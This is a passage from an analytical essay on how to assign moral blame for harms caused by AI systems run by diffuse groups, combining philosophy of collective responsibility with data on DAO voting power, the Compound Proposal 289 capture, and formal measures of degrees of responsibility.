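Collins therefore declines to blame teleological collectives, though she admits that this may seem unsatisfying. We can still blame each member of the plastics lobby for promoting plastics and encouraging the others. Skerker likewise argues in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action* that a group's structure largely determines how much its members are responsible for, with different baselines for organizations and goal-oriented collectives.

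Some philosophers think even loosely organized groups can be responsible. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who openly commit themselves to doing something together, even just walking, form a "plural subject" that can be to blame. Raimo Tuomela holds a similar view about people who think and act as members of a group with shared goals or values. In *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, De Haan (2023) replies that even if such groups are agents, they can't have duties. On Gilbert's account, people who make an agreement can cancel it only together. If three people agree on a plan and then discover that it is wrong, the group stays committed until all three consent to drop it, so any one of them can prevent the group from changing course. De Haan thinks it would be unfair to impose duties on an agent whose response to moral reasons always depends on someone else. He would give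 the duties to the members instead, with each member's duty conditional on the others'.

De Haan sets aside blame for past acts, but his argument bears on it if Collins is right that blame presupposes an earlier duty, which someone could reject. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, argues that only a distinctly Kantian notion of moral responsibility requires a group to have intentions, and she proposes an alternative. If she is right, a group could be responsible without having a mind of its own in List and Pettit's sense. But she is writing about corporations, clubs and nation states, so her proposal helps more with a DAO than with a crowd of hobbyists.

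Held went further and allowed that even a random collection of people can sometimes be responsible, for instance when strangers fail to take a joint action that is obviously needed. But she also thought that if a random collection is responsible, each person in it is. An investigator would therefore do much the same as under individualism and examine the people one by one.

### Fine-tuners, refusal removers and a DAO

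The people who fine-tune a given base model form a diffuse collective. They have different goals, and most have never heard of each other. They can still cause harm as a group. If a popular model has hundreds of unsafe variants, no single fine-tuner made the difference, because the others would have produced plenty anyway. The stroke, however, depended on one hobbyist's choice of data, so the other fine-tuners don't help explain it. An investigator should therefore specify the harm before asking whether a group caused it. The fine-tuners as a group can't be to blame in either case, because they have never decided anything together.

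Developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some people alter open-weight models so that they no longer do. Suppose several hundred of these people meet on a forum, where they share methods, test one another's models and take up each new release within days. They are a teleological collective because they have a common goal and respond to one another. List says in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that when workers go on strike, the agents are still the individual workers, even if they share intentions and bring something about together. The same is true of the forum's members, so if one of their models helps someone commit fraud, the forum itself has made no decision for which it could be blamed.

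Individual members can still be responsible. Someone who improves the method and urges others to use it on every new model is in much the same position as a plastics lobbyist, if the goal is bad. Whether it is bad needs a separate argument, because people also want such models for fiction or security research. The investigator should also look for a smaller group within the larger one. Five moderators who vote on which models the forum will feature have a decision procedure, so they may be an agential collective even though the forum isn't.

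A DAO with binding votes is the best candidate of the three. Its proposals and reports can serve as beliefs and its charter as a statement of goals, and it acts when software or staff carry out the result of a vote. Quarrels among the token holders don't count against it, since List notes that a group agent may contain deep and lasting disagreement, so long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does. But if a small team runs the adviser and treats votes as suggestions rather than binding decisions, the team is more likely to be the agent.

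Whether the DAO is also a moral agent depends on details an investigator can check: whether a member could have objected that the new instructions would hurt people, whether the objection would have reached the voters before the vote closed, and whether any such objection has ever changed a result. A DAO that passes all of these tests has roughly what List asks for. One that fails them all resembles ACME and deserves blame only on a view like Piovarchy's.

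The adviser acts for the DAO but is not a person, which makes the DAO's responsibility harder to judge. Storrs-Fox considers groups that have both people and AI agents as members. Such a group can grasp moral considerations through its human members, but he argues that it is culpable for an action only if people play an appropriate part in bringing it about. People chose the new instructions, so the DAO can be held responsible for them, but nobody chose the reply telling the man to stop taking his blood thinners. The case against the DAO is therefore stronger if it rests on the instructions, and on whatever tests the DAO did or didn't run, than if it rests on that reply.

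### When voting works badly

All of this assumes that the votes express the group's decisions, but in many DAOs hardly anyone votes. On Pettit's account, low turnout does not by itself stop a group from being an agent, because members need only acquiesce, not take part in decisions. To acquiesce is to knowingly go along with the group's procedures and accept that others will play their parts. Members may do so reluctantly, like a worker who takes a bad job to avoid starving. A token holder who ignores every vote has still acquiesced if they know that the results stand. Speculators who don't know that the token carries votes have not acquiesced and hardly count as members.

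Low turnout matters more when it stops the group from changing course. Most DAOs have a quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part for a vote to count. Suppose a doctor reports the stroke, someone proposes restoring the cautious instructions, and the proposal fails three times for lack of a quorum. The DAO can still have a duty to respond because, as de Haan points out, what a group is able to do doesn't depend on what its members are inclined to do. If the token holders could vote and don't bother, the DAO is able to respond and is failing to. If half the tokens sit in accounts whose owners have lost their passwords, the DAO may be unable to act, but it can still be to blame for the original change, which it made when it could still act.

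At the other extreme, one holder may have enough tokens to decide everything. Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a group can act through a single spokesperson whose word settles what the group believes and wants, but he adds that we could equally describe this as one individual pursuing his own aims with other people's help. An example from de Haan gives a reason to prefer the second description. He imagines that a device in John's brain lets a scientist block any change in John's intentions. Even when the scientist chooses not to interfere, it isn't up to John whether he does the right thing, so it would be unfair to give him duties. A DAO whose largest holder can pass or defeat any proposal is in John's position, so the holder, rather than the DAO, is to blame for its decisions, along with anyone who knowingly carried them out.

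The holder's power may have limits, such as a waiting period or another body's veto, and de Haan treats this kind of independence as a matter of degree. An investigator therefore needs to measure how the votes are distributed before deciding who the agent is.

The last problem, shown in the table, is that DAOs often vote on proposals one at a time, and nothing guarantees that the results will be consistent. Pettit's remedy is for members to treat each vote as provisional, check it against earlier ones and, if there is a contradiction, discuss which result to give up. They can also leave the checking to a committee. If nobody will give way, he says, they fail as a group and may have to dissolve. An occasional contradiction shouldn't disqualify a DAO, since people contradict themselves too, but a DAO with no way to notice contradictions is a much weaker candidate for blame.

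Someone usually resolves the contradictions between votes. If token holders vote to allow direct answers, vote against giving them without review, and have also dismissed the pharmacist, whoever runs the adviser has to decide which vote to ignore. That person has more power over the system than the rules suggest, and the investigator should add them to the list. If software carries out each vote automatically, the adviser goes live without either safeguard, and the investigator should ask who set up the software to carry out votes without anyone checking whether they conflicted.

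## Measure who actually governs

The vote that replaced the health adviser's cautious instructions could reflect the wishes of several hundred token holders or of just one, and the DAO's rules would look the same in both cases. To find out, an investigator has to trace the proposal from its first draft to the day the new instructions went live, identify everyone who could have stopped it, and work out how many votes each participant controlled.

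### From proposal to execution

Many DAOs have copied their voting procedure from Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service for cryptocurrency. According to *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024), someone with an idea first tests it in an informal online poll. To call a binding vote, they need at least 25,000 COMP, Compound's governance token. Voting lasts three days, and the quorum is 4% of the token supply.

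A smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, counts the votes. If a proposal passes, it usually waits in a queue for a fixed period, and then anyone can trigger the code that carries it out. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that 24 vote on the blockchain in roughly this way. Nine of the 24 have no waiting period. The others wait one to three days, which gives users who dislike a decision time to take their money out.

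The other 24 DAOs vote on Snapshot, a platform that records votes outside the blockchain. Voting there is free, so more people take part, but no code enforces the result. In almost all of these DAOs, a few trusted people carry out the decision using a shared wallet that needs several of their signatures (a "multisig"). They can also decline to, which *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) counts among the main risks of voting outside the blockchain.

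Token holders can pass their voting power to a delegate instead of voting themselves. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) points out that a delegate may own few tokens and still be one of the most powerful voters. In some DAOs, people who want to vote with their own tokens must first name themselves as their delegate, and not everyone realizes this. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) found that at ENS, a DAO that manages readable names for blockchain accounts, almost 30% of the votes on an average day came from accounts with no voting power.

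### Powers outside the vote

Token holders can only choose among the options on the ballot, so whoever writes the ballot has power that vote counts don't show. In 13 of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, only approved accounts can start a vote. At Maker, which issues a digital currency, anyone can formally submit a proposal, but the official voting site shows only those the core team puts forward.

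Ballot layout may matter too. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) found that votes are associated with the proposal author's choice and with an option's position on the ballot. This doesn't prove that the order changed anyone's mind, since proposal authors may list the most popular option first. But if the adviser's token holders had to choose between "direct answers" and "no change", the investigator should ask who left out a third option, such as direct answers on everything except prescription drugs.

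In 38 of the 48 DAOs, someone can cancel a proposal before it takes effect, even after the vote. This is often its proposer or a committee with a veto. At a DAO called Venus, most of the votes supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the holder of the veto canceled it. Other committees can act without any vote. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aave, another lending service, dealt with a security flaw in November 2023. People with emergency powers paused the affected markets at once, and token holders later voted on how to restore them. The adviser's DAO may have had a similar committee, in which case its members could have blocked the new instructions but didn't.

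An AI agent also depends on whoever controls its servers. A smart contract can move tokens, but it can't log in to a rented computer and rewrite a model's instructions. Someone with the password has to do that, or run a program that does it whenever a vote passes. That person could also change the instructions without a vote, and could probably switch the adviser off. Madhwal and colleagues treat outside services, such as the price feeds that lending DAOs rely on, as part of a DAO's governance, and ask who can choose, pause or replace them. An investigator can ask the same about the adviser's server.

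### Four measures of voting power

Once the investigator knows how much depended on the vote itself, four measures help show who controlled it.

- Turnout is the number of votes cast divided by some larger total, usually the whole token supply.
- The top-holder share is the fraction of votes that the largest holder or delegate controls.
- The effective quorum coalition is the smallest number of the largest delegates who can meet the quorum by themselves.
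- The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter could tip the result.

*Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) defines a voter's Banzhaf index as the chance that a randomly chosen group of the other voters would lose without that voter and win with them. Each such group is a "swing". Calculating the index means checking every possible group, including the empty group and the group of all the other voters, and counting the swings. Dividing a voter's swings by the total for all voters gives that voter's share, which is easier to compare.

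Suppose the adviser's DAO has five delegates with 100 votes between them, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass.

| Delegate | Votes | Swings | Share of all swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 14 | 64% |
| Second | 21 | 2 | 9% |
| Third | 15 | 2 | 9% |
| Fourth | 12 | 2 | 9% |
| Fifth | 10 | 2 | 9% |

The other four delegates can form 16 different groups, and the first delegate turns 14 of them from losing to winning by joining. The exceptions are the empty group, because 42 votes aren't enough to win alone, and the group of all four, which already wins with 58 votes. The second and fifth delegates each change the result in only two cases, by joining the first delegate alone or by joining the other three together. By this measure, a delegate with 21 votes has no more power than one with 10, and someone who paid for the extra 11 gained no power from them.

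The index assumes that everyone votes and that every combination is equally likely. But most DAOs pass a proposal if it gets more votes for than against, so absences can change the result. If the fifth delegate stays away, the second, third and fourth can still outvote the first by 48 to 42. If the second stays away, the other three have only 37 votes, and the first delegate decides alone. The second delegate's larger holding therefore does matter when some delegates don't vote.

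The first delegate can meet a quorum of 40 alone, so the effective quorum coalition is one. That delegate still couldn't pass a proposal if the others came and voted against it, but the quorum would no longer guarantee that several people took part.

### What the data show

Madhwal and colleagues collected their data on 5 October 2026 from Tally, a platform that tracks DAO votes on the blockchain. They began with all 7,864 organizations listed there and removed test projects, duplicates and those that had never had a proposal. Because they were also studying token prices, they kept only DAOs whose tokens they could match to market data, which left 54. They calculated turnout from each DAO's latest completed votes, up to a maximum of 20.

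| Measure | DAOs with data | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 52 | 42% | 5–100% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 52 | 98% | 39–100% |
| Delegates needed for half the delegated votes | 52 | 2 | 1–15 |
| Turnout, as a share of token supply | 50 | 4.3% | 0–100% |
| Delegates needed to meet the quorum | 38 | 1 | 1–18 |

One delegate could meet the quorum alone in 24 of the 38 DAOs with usable data (63%). The share was almost the same among DAOs that had completed a vote in the past year (14 of 23, or 61%), so inactive DAOs don't explain the result.

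The 42% is a share of delegated votes, which can be a small part of the token supply. For example, *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) reports that holders of UNI, the token of the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, had delegated about a fifth of the supply by March 2022. A delegate with 42% of those votes would have controlled about 8% of all UNI. That is still twice Uniswap's 4% quorum, which helps explain how one person can so often meet a quorum.

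Another 11 of the 54 DAOs have the opposite problem. Their quorum is larger than the total number of votes that holders have delegated, so no proposal can pass until holders delegate more. If the adviser's DAO were in this position, it couldn't vote to restore the cautious instructions, even if every active member wanted to.

The sample isn't typical of all DAOs because it leaves out those that vote only on Snapshot and probably misses many that have failed. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) fills some of that gap by studying 872 DAOs on Snapshot from November 2020 to December 2022. It examines how much power is held by contributors, defined as the owners, administrators and developers of DAO projects.

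In the median DAO, contributors cast 4.26% of the votes. But in 66 DAOs they cast more than half on average, and in nine of those nobody else voted. These figures include people who contribute to one DAO and vote in another. When Kitzler and colleagues looked only at people voting in DAOs they had helped build or run, they found 178 DAOs, about one in five, where such people had decided at least one proposal by themselves. The true numbers are probably higher, since the researchers could not identify some contributors from the available records. For the adviser, it would be worth checking whether the developer who wrote the new instructions also had enough votes to approve them.

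Earlier studies found power just as concentrated. Feichtinger and colleagues found that fewer than ten participants held a majority of the voting power in 17 of 21 DAOs in January 2023. Falk and colleagues examined four large DAOs over the period 2020 to 2022. Average turnout ranged from 3.2% to 7.7% of the token supply, and the three or four largest voters could decide almost any vote. Turnout alone can mislead, as two of these DAOs show. Lido, a service for earning income on cryptocurrency, had higher average turnout than Uniswap (5.6% against 4.6%), but its average vote had fewer than seven voters, compared with 773 for Uniswap.

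### Addresses are not people

All of these studies count blockchain addresses, and one person can have many, sometimes because the rules encourage it. When Fritsch and colleagues did their study, an address could pass its votes to only one delegate, so a holder who wanted several delegates had to divide the tokens among several addresses. Fritsch and colleagues searched for addresses that had sent governance tokens to each other and found groups that probably had a single owner. An investigator can do the same, though a transfer between two addresses may also be a sale.

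Counting addresses can also overstate how concentrated ownership is. An exchange may hold tokens for thousands of customers at one address, which then looks like a single very large holder.

Even a correct count of people shows only what they could do. Fritsch and colleagues distinguish potential power from exercised power. A delegate has potential power if they could change a result by voting differently, and exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes. One of Compound's largest delegates could have changed five of the nine results they voted on. Yet the large delegates, who together held at least 90% of the votes, disagreed with the small ones on only 6 of 84 proposals.

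That could mean that large delegates mostly want what everyone else wants, or that small delegates follow them, which is easy because nearly all DAOs show a running count during the vote. Large investors sometimes lose. Falk and colleagues describe a vote on whether to offer Uniswap on another blockchain, in which the investment firm a16z voted no and lost, and several of its own delegates voted yes.

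To test for exercised power in the adviser's case, the investigator can recount the vote without each large delegate in turn. Suppose the first three delegates voted for the new instructions and the other two voted against. The instructions passed 78 to 22, and without the first delegate they would still have passed 36 to 22. The most powerful voter did not change the outcome, which will complicate any attempt to divide the blame. The record should therefore include both what each delegate could have done and what their votes changed.

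### How a small group won a vote at Compound

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large investor known as Humpy, won a vote at Compound over the objections of many community members. Under Proposal 289, Compound would put 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group controlled. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) gives the result as 682,191 votes to 633,636.

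Pahari and colleagues reconstructed how it happened. Over about four months, 29 addresses acquired more than 560,000 COMP through exchanges and borrowed a further 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. People on Compound's forum suspected that the group had about 325,000 tokens, less than half the real figure. Two earlier versions of the proposal failed, and each new version drew fewer votes against it, probably because opponents expected it to fail again. The third vote opened late on a Thursday and ended on Sunday. About 82% of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to organize a response.

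Only 57 addresses voted, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Their votes came to about 13% of the 10 million COMP in existence, which is low but well above the 7.7% average that Falk and colleagues found for Compound in earlier years. The DAO's turnout was usually so low that a burst of buying could both raise it and win the vote. The winning side needed less than 7% of the supply.

It also cost less than research had suggested. In a paper dated less than two weeks before the vote, Falk and colleagues had calculated that an outsider would have had to buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of tokens to change most past votes at the four DAOs. The tokens behind the votes for Proposal 289 were worth about $33 million at the late July price. The group had borrowed some of them and could later sell the rest, so the real cost may have been far lower.

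People disagree about whether this was an attack. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, said it could be considered one if the group kept trying to take funds against the will of all the other delegates. Humpy replied that the money would go into a trust arrangement that didn't let anyone steal it. The trading firm Wintermute had already objected that only the Golden Boys could withdraw it. Someone known as Ogle, one of the five people with keys to the group's shared wallet, hadn't known the vote was happening and doubted that the group meant any harm.

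Nobody seems to have broken the voting rules. "Capture" is still a fair word, because a small group acquired votes for the purpose, revealed its full strength only when it was too late to respond, and won a vote to give it control of other people's money. The word would fit even if Humpy had meant to invest the money well. The two sides reached a truce within days, so the proposal did not take effect and the group never received the COMP. Token holders later voted to give someone a veto.

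Pahari and colleagues name seven other DAOs with the weaknesses that the Golden Boys exploited: anyone can quickly buy votes, last-minute votes can decide the result, and nobody has authority to step in. Of ten known attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five failed, each time because a trusted person or committee blocked the proposal. In one of the successful attempts, someone had a veto but didn't use it.

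Tokens often change hands before a vote. Kitzler and colleagues recalculated 8,116 results using each voter's token holdings on each of the 100 days before the vote. The leading option changed at least once in about 15% of cases, and changes became more frequent as the vote approached. Some of these voters may have bought tokens for other reasons, so the figure doesn't measure vote buying. Anyone investigating the adviser's vote should still check which large voters acquired their tokens in the weeks before it.

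### Shareholders abstain and delegate too

Shareholders vote much more than token holders do. Fritsch and colleagues cite a 2020 study that puts participation among shareholders of US companies at about 70%. Defenders of DAOs can still point out that shareholders also skip votes, and that we don't usually say a company has been captured when a few large investors decide something.

Part of the difference comes from how people measure turnout. The token supply often includes tokens that nobody can vote with yet. In early 2023, for example, one smart contract held about 61% of all ENS tokens for release over several years. In Fritsch and colleagues' data, counting only tokens in circulation raises average turnout at Compound and Uniswap from just under 10% to about 15%, which is still far below 70%.

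The defense of delegation is stronger. Lido held about 150 votes in two years, and few people have time to study that many proposals, so it makes sense to delegate to someone who does. At ENS, about 60% of token holders had a say in the average vote, nearly all through a delegate, so low direct participation there is not evidence that members had lost interest.

Delegation spreads power, though, only if delegates represent many people. Feichtinger and colleagues call someone a community delegate if no single token holder supplies more than half of their votes. Community delegates held about half of the voting power at ENS but only about 10% or less at Compound and Uniswap, and most of the other DAOs in the study resembled Compound and Uniswap. In those DAOs, a large delegate is usually an investor voting with their own tokens or someone voting on an investor's behalf.

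A delegate with 42% of the votes could therefore represent hundreds of people who chose the delegate and can choose another, or act for one rich holder. The public record of delegations usually shows which. If a single address supplied most of the votes behind the adviser's new instructions, the investigator should find out who owns that address.

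## Work out each participant's share of the blame

Suppose the delegates with 42, 21 and 10 votes backed the health adviser's new instructions, and those with 15 and 12 voted against. The proposal needed more than 50 votes and got 73. The investigator now knows how each delegate voted and how much power each had, but the man who had the stroke wants to know how much each is to blame. There are at least five rules for working that out, and they give very different answers.

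### Five rules for dividing blame

The simplest rule is to divide the blame equally among everyone who took part. This requires no evidence about motives, and it is a reasonable guess when several people did much the same thing. But it gives the delegate with 42 votes the same share as the one with 10, and each share shrinks as more people take part. If 97 small holders had also voted yes, each delegate's share would have fallen from a third to a hundredth, even though the delegates had acted no differently.

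*Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) discusses Derek Parfit's argument against a related idea, the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. In Parfit's example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. On the share-of-the-total view, you should join the four, because your share would be 25 lives rather than ten. But then the ten die needlessly, since the miners would have been saved without you.

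Dividing blame by power fits the idea that whoever could most easily have stopped something should bear the most blame for it. On the Banzhaf index, the delegate with 42 votes has 64% of the power and the other four have 9% each. But those figures don't depend on how anyone votes, so the largest delegate would get 64% of the blame even after voting no and losing to the other four. Power is a better guide to who had a duty to examine the proposal beforehand.

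A third option is to divide blame by benefit, because people who profit from a risky activity shouldn't leave victims to bear the harm. But this rule would assign almost no blame to the makers of deepfake models on Civitai, who earned next to nothing in tips, even if they acted out of spite. It could also assign a lot of blame to a token holder who gained from a rise in the token's price but had never heard of the adviser's instructions. Benefit is more relevant to deciding who should help pay compensation.

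A participant's share of the blame may also depend on intent and knowledge. In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) imagines two men who attempt similar murders, one of whom fails by luck. On what he calls the Causal View, the man who failed is less guilty. Parfit prefers the Kantian View, on which both are equally guilty because guilt depends on what people intend and try to do, and luck can't change what someone deserves. But if investigators judged people by what they actually knew, a delegate who approves every proposal unread would be least to blame. Investigators therefore need something like Thompson's standard, which also covers what people should have known.

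The last rule gives each participant full blame. Parfit has a case for this too, in which two men independently shoot him at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. He sees no injustice in punishing each as severely as a successful murderer, and it would indeed be strange to halve their sentences because there were two of them. The rule is much harsher on 300 small holders who each skimmed the proposal and voted yes, since each would be as guilty as someone who had done it all alone. Courts sometimes let a victim collect the full sum from any one member of a group, but that determines who pays, not how guilty each member is.

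None of these rules works alone, and some are about duties or compensation rather than blame. McHugh (2020), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees as saying that degrees of responsibility depend on causal contribution, initiative, authority, gains and voluntariness, so there is no single quantity to divide. An investigator can still ask about each factor for each delegate, starting with whether the delegate contributed at all.

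### Contributions that make no difference alone

When enough people are involved, it is hard to show that any one of them contributed to the result. The hobbyist trained the health model on several thousand forum posts. If any one post had been left out, the chatbot would almost certainly have given the same bad advice, so each author can say that their own post made no difference.

Parfit's best-known example of this puzzle is the Harmless Torturers. In Nefsky's version, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand people each turn a dial by one notch. Each notch raises the electric current through a victim by too little for him to feel, but by the last notch he is in agony. Every torturer can truthfully say that the victim would have felt just as much pain without their turn, yet it is very hard to believe that none of them did anything wrong.

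In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Nefsky asks what puts an act in that set. If 1,000 torturers together harm a victim, one whose own act changed nothing can claim that the harmful set consists of the other 999 acts. Shrader-Frechette objected in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (1987) that Parfit assumed there was an easy, practical way to get from the total effect of a set of acts to responsibility for each act, which is the step an investigator needs.

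By 1988 Parfit had given up this answer. He now preferred to say that pain can get worse without the victim noticing, so each torturer does a little harm to many victims, and this adds up. To test this, he imagines a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday and may press a button. The machines are already half charged, and his uncle says lightning charged them. Parfit thinks pressing the button is equally wrong whether the earlier charge came from lightning or from other torturers, because the effect on the victims is the same. If so, we don't need to appeal to what the torturers do together. But we do have to accept that pain can get worse without anyone being able to feel the difference, which many people find hard to believe.

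Christopher Kutz, whose account Nefsky also examines, holds that people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what the project brings about. Suppose two friends have a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed and ruins it while the other fetches the drinks. The friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong but still owes the gardener an apology, or perhaps some help with the damage.

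This suits a DAO, whose voters knowingly take part in running the adviser. It doesn't cover the forum members, who had no joint project with the hobbyist. Kutz accepts that many collective harms are unstructured in this way.

Nefsky also objects with a case in which each torturer gets fifty dollars, and one of them turns the dial only because she is sure it will change nothing. She may intend just to earn the money, and if her turn does nothing toward the torture, it is hard to see how turning the dial can be her part in the torture. I think this objection is weaker against voters. The DAO's rules count every yes vote toward the result, however lopsided, so anyone who votes yes does part of what the group did.

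Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that there can be harms for which no individual is responsible. Under their causal test, an act contributes to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough for the outcome. The delegates with 42 and 10 votes have 52 together, which is enough to pass the proposal, but 42 alone is not. The delegate with 10 votes therefore contributed, even though the proposal would have passed without those 10 votes.

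Braham and Van Hees hold that a person who contributed to an outcome is responsible for it only if she also chose freely and had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute. They express the second condition through the "avoidance potential" of each option. Someone who voted with a large majority therefore can't use the usual defense that the proposal would have passed without her, because she could have voted no and kept her own vote from contributing. The test is harder to apply to the forum posts, because nobody knows how many posts were enough to produce the bad advice.

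*What Is the Point of Helping?* examines Nefsky's own answer, that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Roughly, an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people do the same. In Parfit's example, many people each pour a pint into a cart that will carry water to thirsty men in the desert. Once the cart is full, another pint doesn't help, because it spills over the side.

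By Nefsky's test, a yes vote helps as long as the result is undecided. If voters can't change their votes, a yes vote cast after the proposal already has 51 votes doesn't help it pass. An investigator can check the timing because the blockchain records when each vote arrived. Voting late probably shouldn't clear someone completely, since a person who waits until the result is certain may be just as willing to cause the harm as the people who voted early.

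### A formula for degrees of responsibility

The test of Braham and van Hees says only whether someone contributed. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure of how much. Someone who wasn't a cause of the outcome has a degree of responsibility of 0. For a voter who was a cause, the degree is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the fewest other votes that must change before this voter's own vote decides the outcome. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. If the vote was 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each voter has degree 1/6.

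Applied to the adviser's five delegates, the formula gives these results:

| Delegate's votes | Degree if 42, 21 and 10 vote yes | Degree if all five vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 21 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 15 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2½ |

In the 73-vote result, switching the largest delegate to no leaves 31 yes votes, too few to pass, so that delegate's degree of responsibility is 1. Switching only the delegate with 21 votes leaves 52, which is still enough. But if the delegate with 10 votes had voted no, the proposal would have had 63 yes votes with the 21 and only 42 without them. The 21 votes become decisive after one other change, so that delegate's degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to the delegate with 10 votes.

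If all five vote yes, nobody is decisive, because 58 votes remain even without the 42. One change is enough to make any of the five decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total. For example, the degrees of the six voters on the winning side of a 6–5 election add up to 6. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the largest delegate's degree of 1/2 that this delegate owes the man half of his medical bills. We could turn the degrees into percentages by dividing each by their sum, which gives 50%, 25% and 25% for the three yes voters. But if the other two delegates also vote yes, each of the five gets 20%, and we are back to equal shares.

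The largest delegate's degree also falls from 1 to 1/2, just because two opponents changed sides. This makes sense as a measure of how much the result depended on that delegate, but using it to measure guilt would reward anyone who expects trouble and rounds up more support than the proposal needs. In Parfit's example of two gunmen, if they agreed in advance that both would shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because it made the other likelier to shoot. An investigator should likewise look for messages in which delegates persuaded one another to vote yes, and count the persuasion separately from the vote.

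Another weakness is that the delegates with 21 and 10 votes get the same degree. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) admits that the definition is naive and considers replacing k with the total weight of the votes that must change. In the 73-vote case, the largest delegate would then get 1, the delegate with 21 votes would get 1/11 (since 10 votes must change), and the delegate with 10 would get 1/22 (since 21 must change). He isn't sure that weights capture everything. If voters with 8 and 3 votes together beat a voter with 10, both were needed, and many people would give both degree 1.

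The result also depends on whether we compare a yes vote with staying away or with voting no. The earlier recount assumed that the largest delegate stayed away, and the proposal still passed by 36 to 22. Had the delegate voted no, the proposal would have lost by 36 to 64, and the formula would give a degree of 1. A no vote seems the fairer comparison for a delegate who had read the proposal and was going to vote anyway.

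The formula so far does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have given their beliefs before acting. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of them has a live bullet, and none of them knows who it is. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

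Suppose the delegate with 21 votes knew how everyone would vote except the delegate with 10, who seemed equally likely to vote yes or no. The first delegate's degree of responsibility for passing the proposal would be 1 if the other voted no, because her vote would then be decisive, and 1/2 if the other voted yes. Her expected degree is therefore 3/4. If she also thought the new instructions had a one-in-ten chance of seriously hurting someone, her degree of blame for such an injury would be 3/4 × 1/10, or 0.075.

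Now suppose that someone had posted test results on the DAO's forum that should have raised her estimate to eight in ten. If we judge her by what she should have believed, her degree of blame is 0.6, which is eight times what it is if we judge her by what she did believe. Nothing in the voting arithmetic changes the answer nearly as much, so investigators with limited time should spend most of it finding out what the delegates could have read.

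Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their formula, and say that both seem necessary for moral questions. Under the formula, a delegate who voted yes to hurt a competitor and one who voted yes to help patients could have the same degree of blame. I would use it to check claims about who mattered to a result, but not to decide how much blame anyone deserves.

### "Someone else would have done it"

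Many contributors will say that refusing would have changed nothing, since someone else was ready to do the same. Thompson objected that this excuse also clears every possible replacement. Chockler and Halpern reach a similar result with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations we allow, and Billy's is 0. Similarly, a hobbyist who published a bad health model may have a lower degree of responsibility if another hobbyist was about to publish an equally bad one, but it would still be above zero.

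*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested how people behave when they have the excuse that their own choice may not change the outcome. The 252 participants, mostly students in Bonn, watched a video of mice being gassed and were then each offered ten euros to let a healthy young mouse die. Of the 124 who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, and each group's eight mice would all die if even one member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took it, and all the mice died.

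(These were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them. The researchers told participants this only afterwards.)

People in the groups were much more likely to take the money if they thought someone else would. We would expect this from people who care about consequences, because refusing then costs ten euros and probably saves no mice. But 17.9% of those who were certain that their own choice couldn't save the mice still turned the money down.

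The researchers repeated the experiment with a choice between ten euros for oneself and fifteen for a charity that helps children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 people decided in groups of eight, where one selfish member cancelled the whole group's donation, and 58.3% of them kept the money. When people played again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those who decided alone.

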